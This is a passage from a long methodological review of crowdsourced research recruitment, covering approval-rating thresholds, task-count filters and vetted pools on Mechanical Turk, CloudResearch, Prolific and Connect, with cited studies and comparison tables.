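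An experiment from January 2023 suggests that experienced workers were also part of the problem. Leimstädtner, Sörries and Müller-Birn (2024), in *Designing Value-Centered Consent Interfaces*, tested consent forms for sharing health data. They required a rating above 95% and 1,000 completed tasks, which excluded newcomers, but still rejected 60.47% of submissions after reviewing them by hand. They report excluding 414 of 621 complete submissions for failing at least two attention checks, which would leave 207 people, yet they analysed 227. The exact share of unusable work is therefore uncertain, but it was more than half. They suspected that workers were using tools to fill in forms and generate text.

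Shimoni and Axelrod acknowledge that some later studies found a benefit from the threshold. In one such comparison, from the summer of 2020, researchers flagged responses from suspicious internet addresses or from people who claimed at least two unlikely traits, such as belonging to a gang and having an artificial limb. They flagged about 38% of responses in a June survey with no approval filter, and about 27% in a July survey with a 95% filter. The surveys also differed in length and pay, so some of the gap may have other causes. Even if the filter caused the whole gap, more than a quarter of the responses collected with it were still suspect.

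### Why requesters approved bad work

Requesters had little reason to reject work. A bad survey response cost them well under a few dollars, and checking it took time. They often couldn't prove that an answer to an opinion question was careless. If they did nothing, Amazon's system approved the work automatically.

Rejecting work could also make recruitment harder. Shimoni and Axelrod note that a researcher who refused to pay the 80% of workers who failed their checks would get a bad reputation, and workers might then avoid the researcher's tasks. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023) surveyed workers on Mechanical Turk, and 36.2% said that a requester's approval rate affects whether they start a task. A researcher could avoid this by approving everything and deleting the bad responses later. That protects the researcher's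 own study, but later requesters won't see the bad work reflected in the workers' approval ratings.

Matherly (2019) examined this leniency in five studies with 1,875 Mechanical Turk workers. People's evaluations of workers showed a positivity bias, which left most workers with ratings too similar to tell them apart. Only the extreme end of the scale and markers of status still distinguished them. The tasks were mostly subjective, so ratings may be more informative for work with right answers, where errors are easier to see.

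An approval rating pools all of a worker's past tasks, which matters when a requester uses it to recruit for a different kind of task. A rating earned by labelling images, where a requester can compare several workers' labels, probably contains more information about accuracy than one earned on surveys. Neither directly shows whether someone will think carefully about which of two chatbot answers is better.

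### Stricter thresholds and Master workers

Matherly recommended raising the threshold to 99%, and other research has found lower quality among workers rated below that level. The table of lenient approval shows why a higher threshold might work. If requesters reject one bad submission in ten, workers can meet a 95% threshold even when half their work is bad, but they can meet a 99% threshold only if no more than a tenth is.

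In the 2024 study, Shimoni and Axelrod asked a separate group of 24 Masters for their approval ratings, which averaged 99.67%. They suggest that a threshold of about 99.6% might therefore select better workers, but they didn't test one. The ratings were self-reported, and the 2014 experiment showed that workers don't always report them accurately. A threshold of 99.6% would also require 249 approvals for every rejection, so a single rejection would exclude a worker with 200 submissions.

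Amazon chose Masters by statistically monitoring their work across many requesters, so the qualification was more informative than the approval rating. Shimoni and Axelrod recommend Masters for studies that don't need a large sample or participants who are new to the task. CloudResearch's *Selecting worker requirements*, however, says there is no evidence that Masters are worth Amazon's extra 5% fee for basic surveys. Two earlier studies had found no advantage, but Shimoni and Axelrod note that one didn't compare the groups statistically and the other relied on Cronbach's alpha. Their own result is the better guide to Mechanical Turk in 2024, when most of the open pool failed the checks and the extra 5% was worth paying.

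However, the filter changed who took part. Masters were on average about 13 years older than unrestricted workers in the main experiment and 15 years older in the replication. Their ages were also more evenly spread, so they may have been a better sample for a study of all adults. A study of people in their twenties would have lost most of its participants.

The age gap may come partly from how long Masters had been on the platform. Workers told Huang and colleagues that Amazon had not awarded the qualification since 2019. If so, every Master in the 2024 study had joined at least five years earlier, and the filter excluded everyone who joined later, however good their work. It would then be hard to tell how much of the Masters' advantage came from Amazon's monitoring and how much from belonging to an older and better pool. Of the workers surveyed, 55.9% called the Masters requirement unreasonable,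 a higher share than for any other filter.

### How workers see rejections

Workers' accounts help explain why a low rating doesn't always mean careless work. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 22.4% said a requester had unfairly rejected their work for being too fast. Others complained of automatic or unexplained rejections. Workers on a forum that the researchers consulted considered a 99% rating unreasonably hard to maintain, and said requiring it mostly penalised people with short records.

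Respondents' median answer for a reasonable minimum rating was 98%, and their average answer was 93.6%. Huang and colleagues recommend 98%, partly because it matches the median. This is a compromise between what requesters want and what workers consider fair. They did not test whether a 98% minimum produces better answers than 95% or 99%.

Their sample was also filtered. They required an approval rating of 97% and at least 100 completed tasks, so the workers hurt most by rejections couldn't answer. Even with this filter, the researchers had to drop 59 of 207 responses because they were spam or incomplete.

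CloudResearch's software for running Mechanical Turk studies used to reject workers automatically if they entered a wrong completion code. Some researchers made errors in setting up their studies, and the software then rejected large numbers of workers who had done nothing wrong. CloudResearch changed the software so that researchers had to reject each worker deliberately.

Turkopticon's *End the Harm of Mass Rejections*, a petition to Amazon's managers, asked for a limit on how far one requester could damage a worker's rating. It gave the example of counting at most ten rejections a day when a requester rejects all of a worker's submissions. The worker would still lose the pay for the uncounted rejections. With this cap, a worker with 1,000 approvals who then received 60 such rejections in one day would have a rating of 99.0% instead of 94.3%. The cap would equally protect a worker who had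 answered all 60 tasks at random. But it would also stop one requester from outweighing the others, and a rating is more informative when it reflects the judgement of many requesters.

### Approval thresholds on Prolific and Connect

Every experiment described above took place on Mechanical Turk, so none shows which threshold, if any, improves a sample on Prolific or Connect. Both platforms already remove people with poor records. Prolific gives participants quality scores that change with approvals, rejections and researchers' reports, and removes anyone with too many rejections. A 95% threshold on either platform therefore probably excludes few additional people.

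Approval on Prolific doesn't mean the data are good either. If a participant has clearly made an effort but the data are poor, Prolific suggests that the researcher consider approving the submission and leaving it out of the analysis. This is fairer to participants than rejecting their work, but someone whose answers several researchers have discarded can still have a perfect rating. Prolific also advises researchers to include their own attention or comprehension checks.

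If most participants have no rejections, a strict minimum of 99% or 100% mainly separates people with one or two rejections from people with none. When records are short, that difference is largely a matter of luck. Before relying on any threshold, a requester should find out what share of otherwise eligible participants it excludes. A threshold that excludes 1% of them can't lower the share of careless participants by more than about one percentage point.

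## Setting a minimum or maximum number of past tasks

Requesters on Mechanical Turk usually combined a minimum approval rating with a minimum completion count. For surveys, the usual minimum was 100 approved tasks, the point at which Amazon began to display a worker's true rating. For data labelling, it was often 5,000. A minimum excludes people with no track record, but those who remain may have seen the study's questions many times before. Some researchers therefore set a maximum instead.

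### Who a minimum shuts out

*Tapped out or barely tapped?* (Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2019) gives the most detailed figures on workers' experience, based on records of more than 100,000 studies that researchers had run through TurkPrime. The team worked for the company that sold TurkPrime's recruitment tools, so they had a commercial interest in showing that the pool of workers was large and underused.

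Between 80,000 and 85,000 American workers took at least one of these tasks in each year from 2016 to 2018, and more than half of them were new that year. Workers with fewer than 1,000 approved tasks made up 72.4% of the pool but did 12.3% of the work. The 11.3% with more than 5,000 approved tasks did nearly two-thirds of the work, and the most active 5.7%, a group of fewer than 5,000 people, did 42.2%. On average, each worker in this most active group did as many tasks as 44 workers with fewer than 1,000 approved tasks.

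The usual minimum for surveys, 100 approved tasks, excluded about 35% of workers. A minimum of 1,000 excluded nearly three-quarters, and a minimum of 5,000 nearly nine in ten. The true shares were probably somewhat lower, because TurkPrime had no access to workers' completion counts. Robinson and colleagues instead inferred each worker's count from the strictest requirement the worker had ever met, so they would have counted someone with 3,000 approved tasks as a beginner if that person had only taken studies open to everyone.

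Removing the minimum brings back few newcomers. When Robinson and colleagues posted a study with no filters, only seven of about 250 participants had fewer than 100 approved tasks, while 85% had more than 1,000 and 63% had at least 5,000. This is evidence, at least for a single study, against the team's belief that requesters' filters were the main reason the same people filled most studies. Experienced workers spend more time on the platform and use software to grab desirable tasks, so they take most of the places even when newcomers are eligible.

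### How newcomers' answers compared

Robinson and colleagues tested whether newcomers gave worse answers by recruiting three groups of about 250 people for a 15-minute survey. The standard group had approval ratings of at least 95% and more than 100 approved tasks, the open group faced no filters, and the inexperienced group had fewer than 50 approved tasks. About a year later, after a scare over data quality on Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2018, they repeated the study with about 150 standard and 150 inexperienced workers.

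Everyone answered four attention checks and a personality questionnaire that included ten pairs of contradictory statements. They also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles that each have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

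| Measure | Standard, study 1 | Open, study 1 | Inexperienced, study 1 | Standard, study 2 | Inexperienced, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed all four attention checks | 81.2% | 78.8% | 78.6% | 90.7% | 78.8% |
| Not clearly more consistent than random answers | 11.7% | 8.2% | 3.5% | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| Average time in minutes | 12.7 | 12.8 | 17.8 | 12.2 | 18.7 |
| Had seen the reflection test before | 75.0% | 71.4% | 27.6% | 85.4% | 20.5% |
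| Reflection test score, out of 3 | 2.01 | 1.74 | 1.28 | 2.03 | 0.83 |
| Democrats | 48.2% | 45.8% | 30.6% | 51.7% | 44.0% |
| No party preference | 1.6% | 5.4% | 14.9% | 0% | 9.3% |
| Christians | 38.4% | 40.8% | 53.8% | 34.4% | 50.7% |
| Household income above $100,000 | 12.5% | 13.3% | 20.1% | 10.6% | 20.7% |

In the first study, the three groups passed the attention checks at similar rates. In the second, 21% of the inexperienced workers failed at least one check, compared with 9% of the standard group. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, although Robinson and colleagues describe the standard group as only slightly better. But the inexperienced workers' answers were at least as consistent in both studies. One possible reason is that experienced workers have seen hundreds of attention checks and know what to look for, which helps them much less to answer 54 personality questions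 consistently.

Newcomers were also more often Christian, less often Democrats, and more likely to have a high income or a postgraduate degree. If everyone excluded by a minimum of 100 tasks resembled these newcomers, the sample would understate the share of Christians among all workers by between 5 and 6 percentage points, according to the bias formula.

Newcomers were also more willing to gamble in the Asian disease problem, where participants choose between a programme that is certain to save 200 of 600 people and a gamble with the same average result. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 77% of the standard group in the first study chose the certain programme, compared with 61% of newcomers. When they were described as deaths, the figures were 48% and 30%. Across both studies and both wordings, the gap between the groups was 12 to 19 points. The change in wording shifted both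 groups by similar amounts (29 points for the standard group and 31 for newcomers in the first study, 32 and 36 in the second). A minimum completion count would therefore have biased an estimate of how cautious workers are, but it would hardly have changed the measured effect of the wording. It isn't clear how much of the gap comes from different kinds of people and how much from experience, since about a third of the standard group had seen the problem before.

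The trolley problem gave a different result. Participants said whether they would sacrifice one person to save five, either by turning a runaway trolley onto another track or by pushing a bystander in front of it. Among newcomers in the first study, the share willing to turn the trolley was 73.5 percentage points higher than the share willing to push the bystander. In the standard group, the gap was 48.4 points. In the second study the gaps were 61.4 and 48.3 points, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. A third experiment, in which an arbitrary number influenced guesses about the height of Mount Everest, worked about equally well in every group, and few people in any group had seen it before.

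### What practice does to scores and effects

Experienced workers are people who chose to stay on the platform, so comparing them with newcomers can't isolate the effect of practice. Chandler, Paolacci and colleagues (2015), in *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes*, avoided this problem by giving the same people the same 12 experimental tasks twice, a few days, a week or a month apart. The Association for Psychological Science's *Watch Out for the Experienced Study Participant* reports that the average effect fell from 0.82 standard deviations to 0.63. It fell most when people were in a different condition the second time, for example when they read about deaths after reading about lives saved. The researchers had no direct evidence of why the effects shrank.

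If everyone in the sample has recently done the same task, the effect would be 0.63 rather than 0.82, and a study would need about 70% more participants to detect it. If only a third have done the task, as with the Asian disease problem in the standard group, the average effect would be about 0.76, and the study would need about 17% more participants. The second estimate assumes that older exposures reduce the effect as much as recent ones, which is probably too pessimistic.

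Practice raises scores on tests with right answers. In 2016, Woike (2019), in *Upon Repeated Reflection*, gave 1,966 Mechanical Turk workers one of four versions of the bat-and-ball puzzle. On the original, 43.5% answered correctly. Another version looked almost the same but stated that the bat cost $1, so the ball cost 10 cents. In that version, 13.3% answered 5 cents, the right answer to the original puzzle, and these workers had completed far more tasks than those who correctly answered 10 cents. In a third version, which asked for the price of the bat, 57% gave a price for the ball.

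Experience didn't make workers better at such puzzles in general. The success rate on the bat-and-ball puzzle rose with the number of past tasks only among workers who said they had seen it before, reaching about 80% for the most experienced of them. When Woike wrote new puzzles of the same kind, most workers fell for the obvious wrong answer again.

Some workers had also memorised mistakes. In a 2019 survey of 1,011 workers, about two-thirds had seen the bat-and-ball puzzle, nearly all of them on Mechanical Turk. Of the workers who had seen it, 27.5% said they remembered the answer and 62.7% said they remembered how to work it out. But a third of those who said they remembered the answer, and 41% of those who said they remembered the method, gave the wrong answer of 10 cents. Only about 5% of those who had seen the puzzle had received feedback on it.

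This partly explains why the test still works. Woike reviews several large studies, including one of 14,000 participants, in which scores rose with repetition but still predicted other abilities about as well as before. The people who find the right answer on a second or third attempt tend to be the more reflective ones, so repetition changes the ranking of participants less than it changes the average. But the average does become misleading. Workers in a 2018 sample scored 1.93 out of 3, while members of a commercial survey panel, who had probably seen the test less often, scored 0.45, though the two groups surely differed in other ways. A researcher who sets a high minimum count and compares the result with published norms could easily mistake Mechanical Turk workers for unusually reflective people.

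For experiments, the misread puzzles are more worrying than the inflated scores, because many experiments depend on a small change to a familiar text, and experienced workers are the most likely to answer the version they remember. Woike suggests changing the numbers in well-known puzzles and adding comprehension checks that stress how a task differs from the familiar one.

### Labelling tasks and the work needed to qualify

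When a task has a right answer and isn't a well-known puzzle, experience could help. In the 2014 experiment behind the 95% threshold, workers with more than 500 past tasks passed more attention checks than those with fewer than 100, but the experiment didn't test skill. Kummerfeld (2021) tested skill with two language tasks in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*. In one, workers read a 244-word document and marked every mention of two particular people or things. In the other, which is much easier, they judged how positive or negative ten short texts were.

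Kummerfeld combined three ranges of approval rating (97–98%, 98–99% and 99–100%) with five ranges of completion count, and recruited about 15 workers for each of the 15 combinations. On the harder task, fewer than a quarter of workers rated below 99% reached the required accuracy, however many tasks they had done. Among workers rated 99% or higher, accuracy rose with completion count. On the easier task, workers rated below 99% also did poorly, but among those rated 99% or higher, workers with middling completion counts did worse than those with low or high counts. The best group on both tasks had ratings of at least 99% and more than 5,000 approved tasks.

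The clear difference at 99% supports a stricter approval threshold for this kind of work. The evidence on completion counts is weaker because the groups were small. If 60% of all workers of a given type can do a task, a random group of 15 will often have a success rate anywhere from 35% to 85%, so the dip at middling completion counts may be due to chance.

Most workers who opened the harder task left without submitting it: 657 left and 216 finished, compared with 30 and 224 on the easier task. Leaving doesn't reduce a worker's approval rating or the pay they have already earned. More people left the harder task in the groups that scored well, so part of the experienced workers' advantage may be that those who would have done badly realised this and left. A requester who only wants accurate labels benefits either way, but the result doesn't show that experienced workers in general would do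 the task well. Even in a follow-up that required a 99% approval rating and 1,000 past tasks, 32 of 92 workers fell short of the required accuracy.

Kummerfeld concludes that requesters could lower the minimum from 5,000 to 2,500 with little loss of quality, and recommends either dropping it or running a small trial to find the lowest count that works. The main reason is that the minimum harms workers. An earlier study of earnings found that 19% of tasks required a minimum count, and that these paid a median of $4.14 an hour, while the median worker earned $2.54. Newcomers had to build up their count on the remaining tasks, and experienced workers on forums advised them to focus on reaching approval milestones before worrying about money.

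Kummerfeld estimates from several Reddit threads that workers took a median of 2.25 months to reach 5,000 approvals. At 20 hours a week, that is almost 200 hours, or 140 seconds per task. A worker earning $2.54 an hour would have made about $900 less over those hours than at the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. The estimate is rough, since it comes from a handful of posts with answers from one month to a year, and one of the workers reported making over $1,100 in the first month. Even so, when a requester who pays well requires 5,000 approvals, the work is open only to people who have already done thousands of other tasks, most of them for very little pay.

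This probably also affects who remains in the sample. People with better options are less likely to spend months working for a few dollars an hour. That would fit Robinson and colleagues' finding that high incomes were more common among newcomers than in the standard group.

### Newcomers during the pandemic

A later study, *Turking in the time of COVID* (Arechar and Rand, 2021), was much less favourable to newcomers. It analysed 15,539 responses from 23 studies that Arechar and Rand's research group ran on Mechanical Turk between February and July 2020. Until 24 February, the group required at least 100 past tasks and a 95% approval rating. It then opened its studies to every worker in the United States. On 16 March, the government announced social distancing measures, and millions of people lost their jobs. The share of new accounts in each study rose from 17% to 34%.

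The researchers compared workers first recruited under the old filter, before 16 March, with workers first recruited without it, after that date. All the figures below are from studies run after 16 March.

| Measure | Old filter | No filter, before 16 March | No filter, after 16 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected through a suspicious internet provider | 3% | 14% | 10% |
| Failed a simple attention check | 3% | 23% (both unfiltered groups together) | 23% (both unfiltered groups together) |
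| Gave at least one odd answer on the reflection test | 15% | 29% | 38% |
| Gave consistent personal details in a follow-up | 97% | 91% | 88% |

An odd answer is neither correct nor the obvious mistake, which suggests that the person misread the question or guessed. Few of the new recruits seem to have clicked at random throughout. The new recruits rarely failed both attention checks in the studies that had two, rarely gave more than one odd answer, and took longer than workers recruited under the old filter.

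Compared with those workers, the people who arrived after 16 March were younger, more often male, less often white and more favourable to the Republican Party. These differences brought the sample closer to the national average. Random answers could produce the same pattern, because they would spread people evenly across the options and create implausible numbers of non-white Republicans. Arechar and Rand repeated the comparison without the suspicious accounts, and all the demographic differences remained. In a smaller follow-up limited to people who had described themselves consistently, the differences in age and party remained, but the differences in gender and ethnicity did not.

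Another research team had used TurkPrime's records and found no change in the demographics of Mechanical Turk workers during the pandemic. Arechar and Rand suggest that most academics using TurkPrime had kept the standard filter. If so, the change would not have shown up in those records because of the filter.

These results partly conflict with those of Robinson and colleagues, who found that newcomers were attentive. In their second study, 21% of inexperienced workers failed at least one attention check, close to the 23% here, although the checks were different. The main disagreement is with their first study, which found no gap in attention, and with the consistency scores, for which Arechar and Rand had no direct equivalent.

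The two teams also studied different people. Robinson and colleagues recruited workers with fewer than 50 approved tasks. Arechar and Rand couldn't see anyone's completion count, so their "new" participants were new to their research group, and some may have already completed thousands of tasks. The old filter had also excluded anyone with a rating below 95%. In their second study, Robinson's team blocked people who were hiding their location, while the pandemic samples included many people with suspicious connections.

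The pandemic itself explains less of the attention gap. Gureckis Lab's *Mechanical Turk* (2021) speculates that earlier workers had done tasks partly for fun, while the new ones were replacing lost income and looked for shortcuts such as scripts that fill in forms. That may be true of some, but shortcuts would be expected to make workers faster, and the new recruits were slower than those who had passed the old filter. The gap also appeared among people recruited before 16 March, which points to the removal of the filter more than to the loss of jobs.

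Participants did slightly better on attention checks as they took more of the group's studies, but workers recruited under the old filter did better at every level of experience, so practice alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. One explanation is that careless workers tend to give up or lose access before they reach 100 approved tasks, so a minimum count works more by screening them out than by ensuring that workers have had practice.

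By 2024 that selection had stopped working on Mechanical Turk. *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk* (Kay, 2025) compared 600 workers who had done more than 500 tasks and had approval ratings above 95% with 400 workers recruited seven months earlier without filters. Answers to opposing statements, which should correlate negatively, were as likely to correlate positively with the filter as without it. Basic screening for careless answers removed 61% of the experienced workers and 47% of the unfiltered ones. Many people had evidently built up long records of approved work while answering carelessly.

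### Choosing between a minimum, a cap and reserved places

A requester can set a minimum number of past tasks, set a maximum (a cap), or reserve a fixed share of places for workers who have done few tasks. The table estimates the effect each option would have had on Mechanical Turk before 2020. It uses results from Robinson and colleagues' second study and their figure of 35% for workers with fewer than 100 tasks.

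| Rule | Participants with under 100 tasks | Christians | Had seen the reflection test | Passed all four checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of 100 tasks | 0% | 34% | 85% | 91% |
| No rule on task count | 3% | 35% | 84% | 90% |
| 35% of places reserved for newcomers | 35% | 40% | 63% | 87% |
| Only workers with under 100 tasks | 100% | 51% | 21% | 79% |

The calculation treats everyone with fewer than 100 tasks like the inexperienced group, and everyone else like the standard group. The standard group probably consisted mostly of very active workers, so it represents people with a few hundred tasks poorly. Even so, the table shows that dropping the minimum alone makes almost no difference, so a requester who wants newcomers has to recruit them deliberately.

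A minimum makes most sense for tasks with right answers, provided a small trial shows that experienced workers are more accurate. Robinson and colleagues also expect experienced workers to be better for long or tedious tasks and for studies that need the same people to return, though they note there is little research on this.

A maximum suits experiments that use well-known materials. Robinson and colleagues suggest a maximum of 5,000 past tasks for many studies, which would have excluded only 11% of workers. Judging by how much work each group did, workers with fewer than 1,000 tasks would still have taken only about a third of the places, although they made up four-fifths of those eligible. A much lower maximum gives a more naive sample but excludes experienced workers' opinions, which is as much a source of bias as excluding newcomers' opinions.

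Reserving places for workers with different levels of experience is the best choice for most studies of opinion, because the sample can then match the mix of experience in the pool. Robinson and colleagues propose giving 70% of places to workers with fewer than 1,000 past tasks, and setting some aside for those with fewer than 100. A requester can do this by posting the same study twice with different filters, and can then check whether the two groups answer differently. However, more participants will probably fail attention checks.

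Recruiting newcomers doesn't have to take long. Both inexperienced samples filled about as fast as the standard ones. Robinson and colleagues also picked 100 workers at random from those who had done between 1 and 100 tasks in the previous month, and invited only them to a study. Forty-eight completed it, most within five days.

None of the experiments above shows what number to choose for the Prolific filter on past studies that Damer announced. A maximum also doesn't guarantee that participants are naive, because former Mechanical Turk workers start on Prolific with a count of zero, however often they have answered the bat-and-ball puzzle. Even on Mechanical Turk, between 20% and 28% of workers with fewer than 50 tasks had already seen the reflection test. If prior exposure could change the result, the requester should ask participants about it directly, but only after they have answered,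 so that the question doesn't alert them.

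## Choosing a platform or a pre-screened pool

Approval ratings and completion counts depend on earlier requesters, who approved nearly everything. A pre-screened pool avoids this because someone tests the workers directly. Amazon's Masters were one such pool. CloudResearch's Approved Group was much larger and is better documented, but it drew on Mechanical Turk and so ended when that marketplace closed.

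### How CloudResearch vetted workers

CloudResearch vetted about 165,000 Mechanical Turk workers from 2020 onwards, approving about 100,000 and blocking about 65,000 (Hauser, Moss and colleagues, 2022, *Evaluating CloudResearch’s Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality*).

In 2018 CloudResearch introduced a list on which researchers could put anyone whose data looked bad. This kept the worker out of that researcher's future studies but didn't affect their pay or approval rating. CloudResearch then looked for workers whom several researchers had listed. It also gave workers its own test surveys, using a large library of questions so that nobody saw the same ones repeatedly. It also used software to check for technical signs of cheating, such as joining a US study from abroad, using a plug-in to fill in grids of questions, or attempting a survey twice from the same device.

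The exclusion list gave researchers a way to report bad work without rejecting it. Requesters rejected only 0.5% of 40 million submissions made through CloudResearch. Hauser and colleagues cite 8% to 12% as the usual share of poor responses, so requesters rejected at most about one bad response in 16. At that rate, a worker could answer carelessly 80% of the time and still have a 95% approval rating.

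To test the vetting, Hauser and colleagues recruited 300 approved workers, 300 blocked workers and a standard sample of 300 workers with at least 100 approved tasks and an approval rating of at least 95%. The survey was expected to take 12 minutes and paid $1.25.

| Measure | Approved | Standard | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension, out of 6 | 5.25 | 4.61 | 3.57 |
| Attention checks passed, out of 4 | 3.87 | 3.42 | 3.02 |
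| Common-sense puzzles, out of 3 | 2.65 | 2.26 | 1.83 |
| Would pay over $20 for a soda | 3.0% | 18.8% | 35.8% |
| Admitted looking up answers when asked not to | 3.3% | 14.6% | 26.1% |
| Left the survey window during those questions | 18.3% | 28.9% | 33.2% |
| Difference between the two trolley problems | 62 points | 43 points | 21 points |

Approved workers also gave more consistent answers to opposing personality statements and described simple pictures more accurately. Using them helped some experiments more than others. By the inverse-square rule, a study of the trolley problem would need about twice as many standard workers as approved ones. In an anchoring experiment, people estimated the product of the numbers from 1 to 8 after seeing them in ascending or descending order. The anchoring effect was about as strong among standard workers as among approved ones, but blocked workers showed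 no effect.

Several of the researchers worked for CloudResearch, which sold access to the pool. The team also recruited a fourth group, with approval ratings of at least 99% and at least 1,000 approved tasks, but chose not to interpret its results because CloudResearch had already vetted over 95% of this group and fewer than 3,500 such workers existed. The small number of workers is a fair objection to using the filter for large studies, but the comparison would still have shown how much the vetting added to a strict rating requirement, which any requester could set for free.

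The approved workers' demographics were fairly close to those of standard Mechanical Turk samples. Women made up 60% of the approved group and 54% of the standard population, and Democrats made up 46% and 45%. Hispanic workers made up 10% of the approved group and 15% of the standard population, but some of that difference may not be real, since people who pretend to live in the United States or click at random also give false demographics. Hauser and colleagues didn't compare the groups' opinions apart from party, so the study is much better evidence about carelessness than about selection bias.

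### Comparisons between platforms

Some of the best evidence for CloudResearch's vetting comes from *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research* (Peer, Rothschild and colleagues, 2021). Three of the five researchers worked for Prolific, a competitor. The paper reports two studies. The first, in September 2020, had 2,429 American participants from Mechanical Turk, CloudResearch's Mechanical Turk service, Prolific, and two commercial panels, Qualtrics and Dynata. Commercial panels sign people up in advance and invite them to particular surveys, while people on Prolific and Mechanical Turk choose from a list.

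The researchers used no quality filters in the first study, and Prolific did best. CloudResearch objected that the researchers had deliberately switched off its tools, many of which were on by default, without saying so in their manuscript. The objection is fair, because Prolific's vetting can't be switched off, so the study compared a vetted pool with unvetted workers. Prolific's *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research* explains that the platform has no option to block low-quality participants because it aims for good data from everyone in its pool.

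The second study, in March 2021, had 1,461 participants from Mechanical Turk, CloudResearch and Prolific. All had approval ratings of at least 95% and at least 100 past submissions, and this time the researchers also turned on CloudResearch's block on low-quality workers. CloudResearch's participants now passed more attention checks than Prolific's, and the two had almost the same overall quality score. The Mechanical Turk participants met the same minimum rating and count but were not vetted, and they did far worse, which is good evidence that the vetting caused the difference.

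In *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), who had no ties to the platforms, compared about 500 Americans from each of four paid sources, along with 555 students. They required a 95% approval rating and 100 past surveys wherever the platform allowed it, and used CloudResearch's approved list. Participants counted as high quality if they failed no more than one of five attention checks, took at least three minutes, gave sensible written answers, had a location that no other participant shared, and said that their own data were good.

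| Measure | Mechanical Turk | CloudResearch | Prolific | Qualtrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer, no filters: passed both attention checks | 45.5% | 46.6% | 68.7% | 22.5% |
| Peer, no filters: understood both sets of instructions | 42% | 45% | 81% | 52% |
| Peer, with filters: quality score out of 7 | 4.55 | 5.78 | 5.87 | – |
| Douglas: high-quality participants | 26% | 62% | 68% | 53% |
| Douglas: cost per high-quality participant | $4.36 | $2.00 | $1.90 | $8.17 |
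| Douglas: average age | 39 | 42 | 37 | 64 |
| Douglas: women | 36% | 51% | 68% | 67% |
| Douglas: median surveys in the past week | 15 | 40 | 13.5 | 5 |

The small gap between Prolific and CloudResearch in the study by Douglas and colleagues depends partly on whether participants admitted that their data were poor, a measure that penalises honest participants. The bottom rows matter more for selection bias. CloudResearch's vetted workers were attentive, but half reported taking at least 40 surveys in the previous week, so they were a poor choice for experiments with well-known materials. Two-thirds of the Prolific sample were women. The researchers collected these data before July 2021, when a blogger promoted Prolific to an audience of mostly young women and skewed its pool further.

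Both comparisons are more than five years old, and neither covers Connect, the platform that replaced CloudResearch's Mechanical Turk service. The companies' own figures are newer but selective, since neither company has much reason to publicise an unfavourable comparison. Prolific quotes a 2025 comparison that found its participants the most attentive and reliable. Roth reports attention-check pass rates of 85% to 90% on Connect in *Ensuring Data Quality in Online Experiments*, on CloudResearch's website.

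### Whether quality and representativeness trade off

Stagnaro and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison that also covers Connect. In *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples*, they gave the same survey to 13,053 people in nine samples between June 2022 and November 2023, using each platform's standard settings. They combined attention, effort, honesty, speed and dropout into an index of response validity, and measured representativeness against the 2020 American National Election Studies, a high-quality national survey.

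Samples from Forthright and Lucid, a commercial panel service, came closest to the national survey in demographics and attitudes. But Forthright was in the middle tier for validity and Lucid was in the lowest. Prolific and Connect were in the top tier for validity but were less representative. These results suggest a trade-off between validity and representativeness, although the open Mechanical Turk sample did badly on both.

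One likely reason is the device people used. Stagnaro and colleagues found that about 70% of respondents on Lucid and Forthright used a phone, compared with fewer than 10% elsewhere. In the first study by Peer and colleagues, people on computers gave better data than phone users from the same source. A requester could improve quality by excluding phones, but would lose everyone who takes surveys only on a phone.

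A requester can still improve either data quality or representativeness without giving up the other. Stagnaro and colleagues recruited from Prolific and Connect both with and without demographic quotas, and all four samples were in the top tier for validity, so quotas on a vetted platform need not lower quality much. Two simple attention checks at the start of the survey raised average validity across the nine samples from 0.771 to 0.822, with the largest gains in the worst samples, and did not make the samples noticeably less representative.

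Again, how much representativeness matters depends on the research question. One experiment described the same government spending either as "welfare" or as help for "the poor". The wording changed people's answers in every sample, but its effect differed by party, race and age only in the more representative samples. Reweighting the others corrected the average effect but did not recover those differences.

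Attentive people from different sources also differ in ways that quotas don't usually cover. Cohen, Lempert and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation*, analysed 1,758 Americans recruited in 2021 from three commercial panels and three platforms where people choose their studies. Everyone had passed the attention checks and used a computer. At age 48 and with the same education, panel members scored about 11 percentage points lower on a vocabulary test than people from the platforms. They also described themselves as less open and less conscientious. A requester who chooses a source for its data quality may therefore also be choosing people with larger vocabularies.

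Opinions about AI can also differ between recruitment sources. In late 2024, 1,510 people in Prolific's "Representative Sample" and 1,099 people recruited through Ipsos and other panels answered the same survey. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* found significant differences between their answers. Prolific's sample had quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation, while the Ipsos sample was also balanced by region, education and income. Because the Ipsos sample also came from commercial panels, the differences don't show which result was closer to the truth.

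The word "representative" in a product's name means only that the sample matches the population on the listed characteristics. In a talk to American pollsters, Langer (2026) quoted their professional association's advice to avoid claiming that panels people volunteer to join are representative.

For tasks with right answers, a vetted pool is the obvious choice. To measure public opinion, a requester can add quotas to a vetted platform or add early attention checks to a broader panel. The second option is probably better when the result depends on differences between social groups, since the panels reproduced those differences and the vetted samples often didn't.

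### Filters based on what people say about themselves

Many studies need a particular group, such as parents or people with a certain illness, and the requester usually has to trust what participants say about themselves. Sharpe Wessling, Huber and Netzer (2017), in *MTurk Character Misrepresentation*, measured how often participants misrepresent themselves. One of them had once asked for workers who had written more than ten reviews on Yelp. Almost 900 people began the study, and all but 33 dropped out when asked for a screenshot to prove it.

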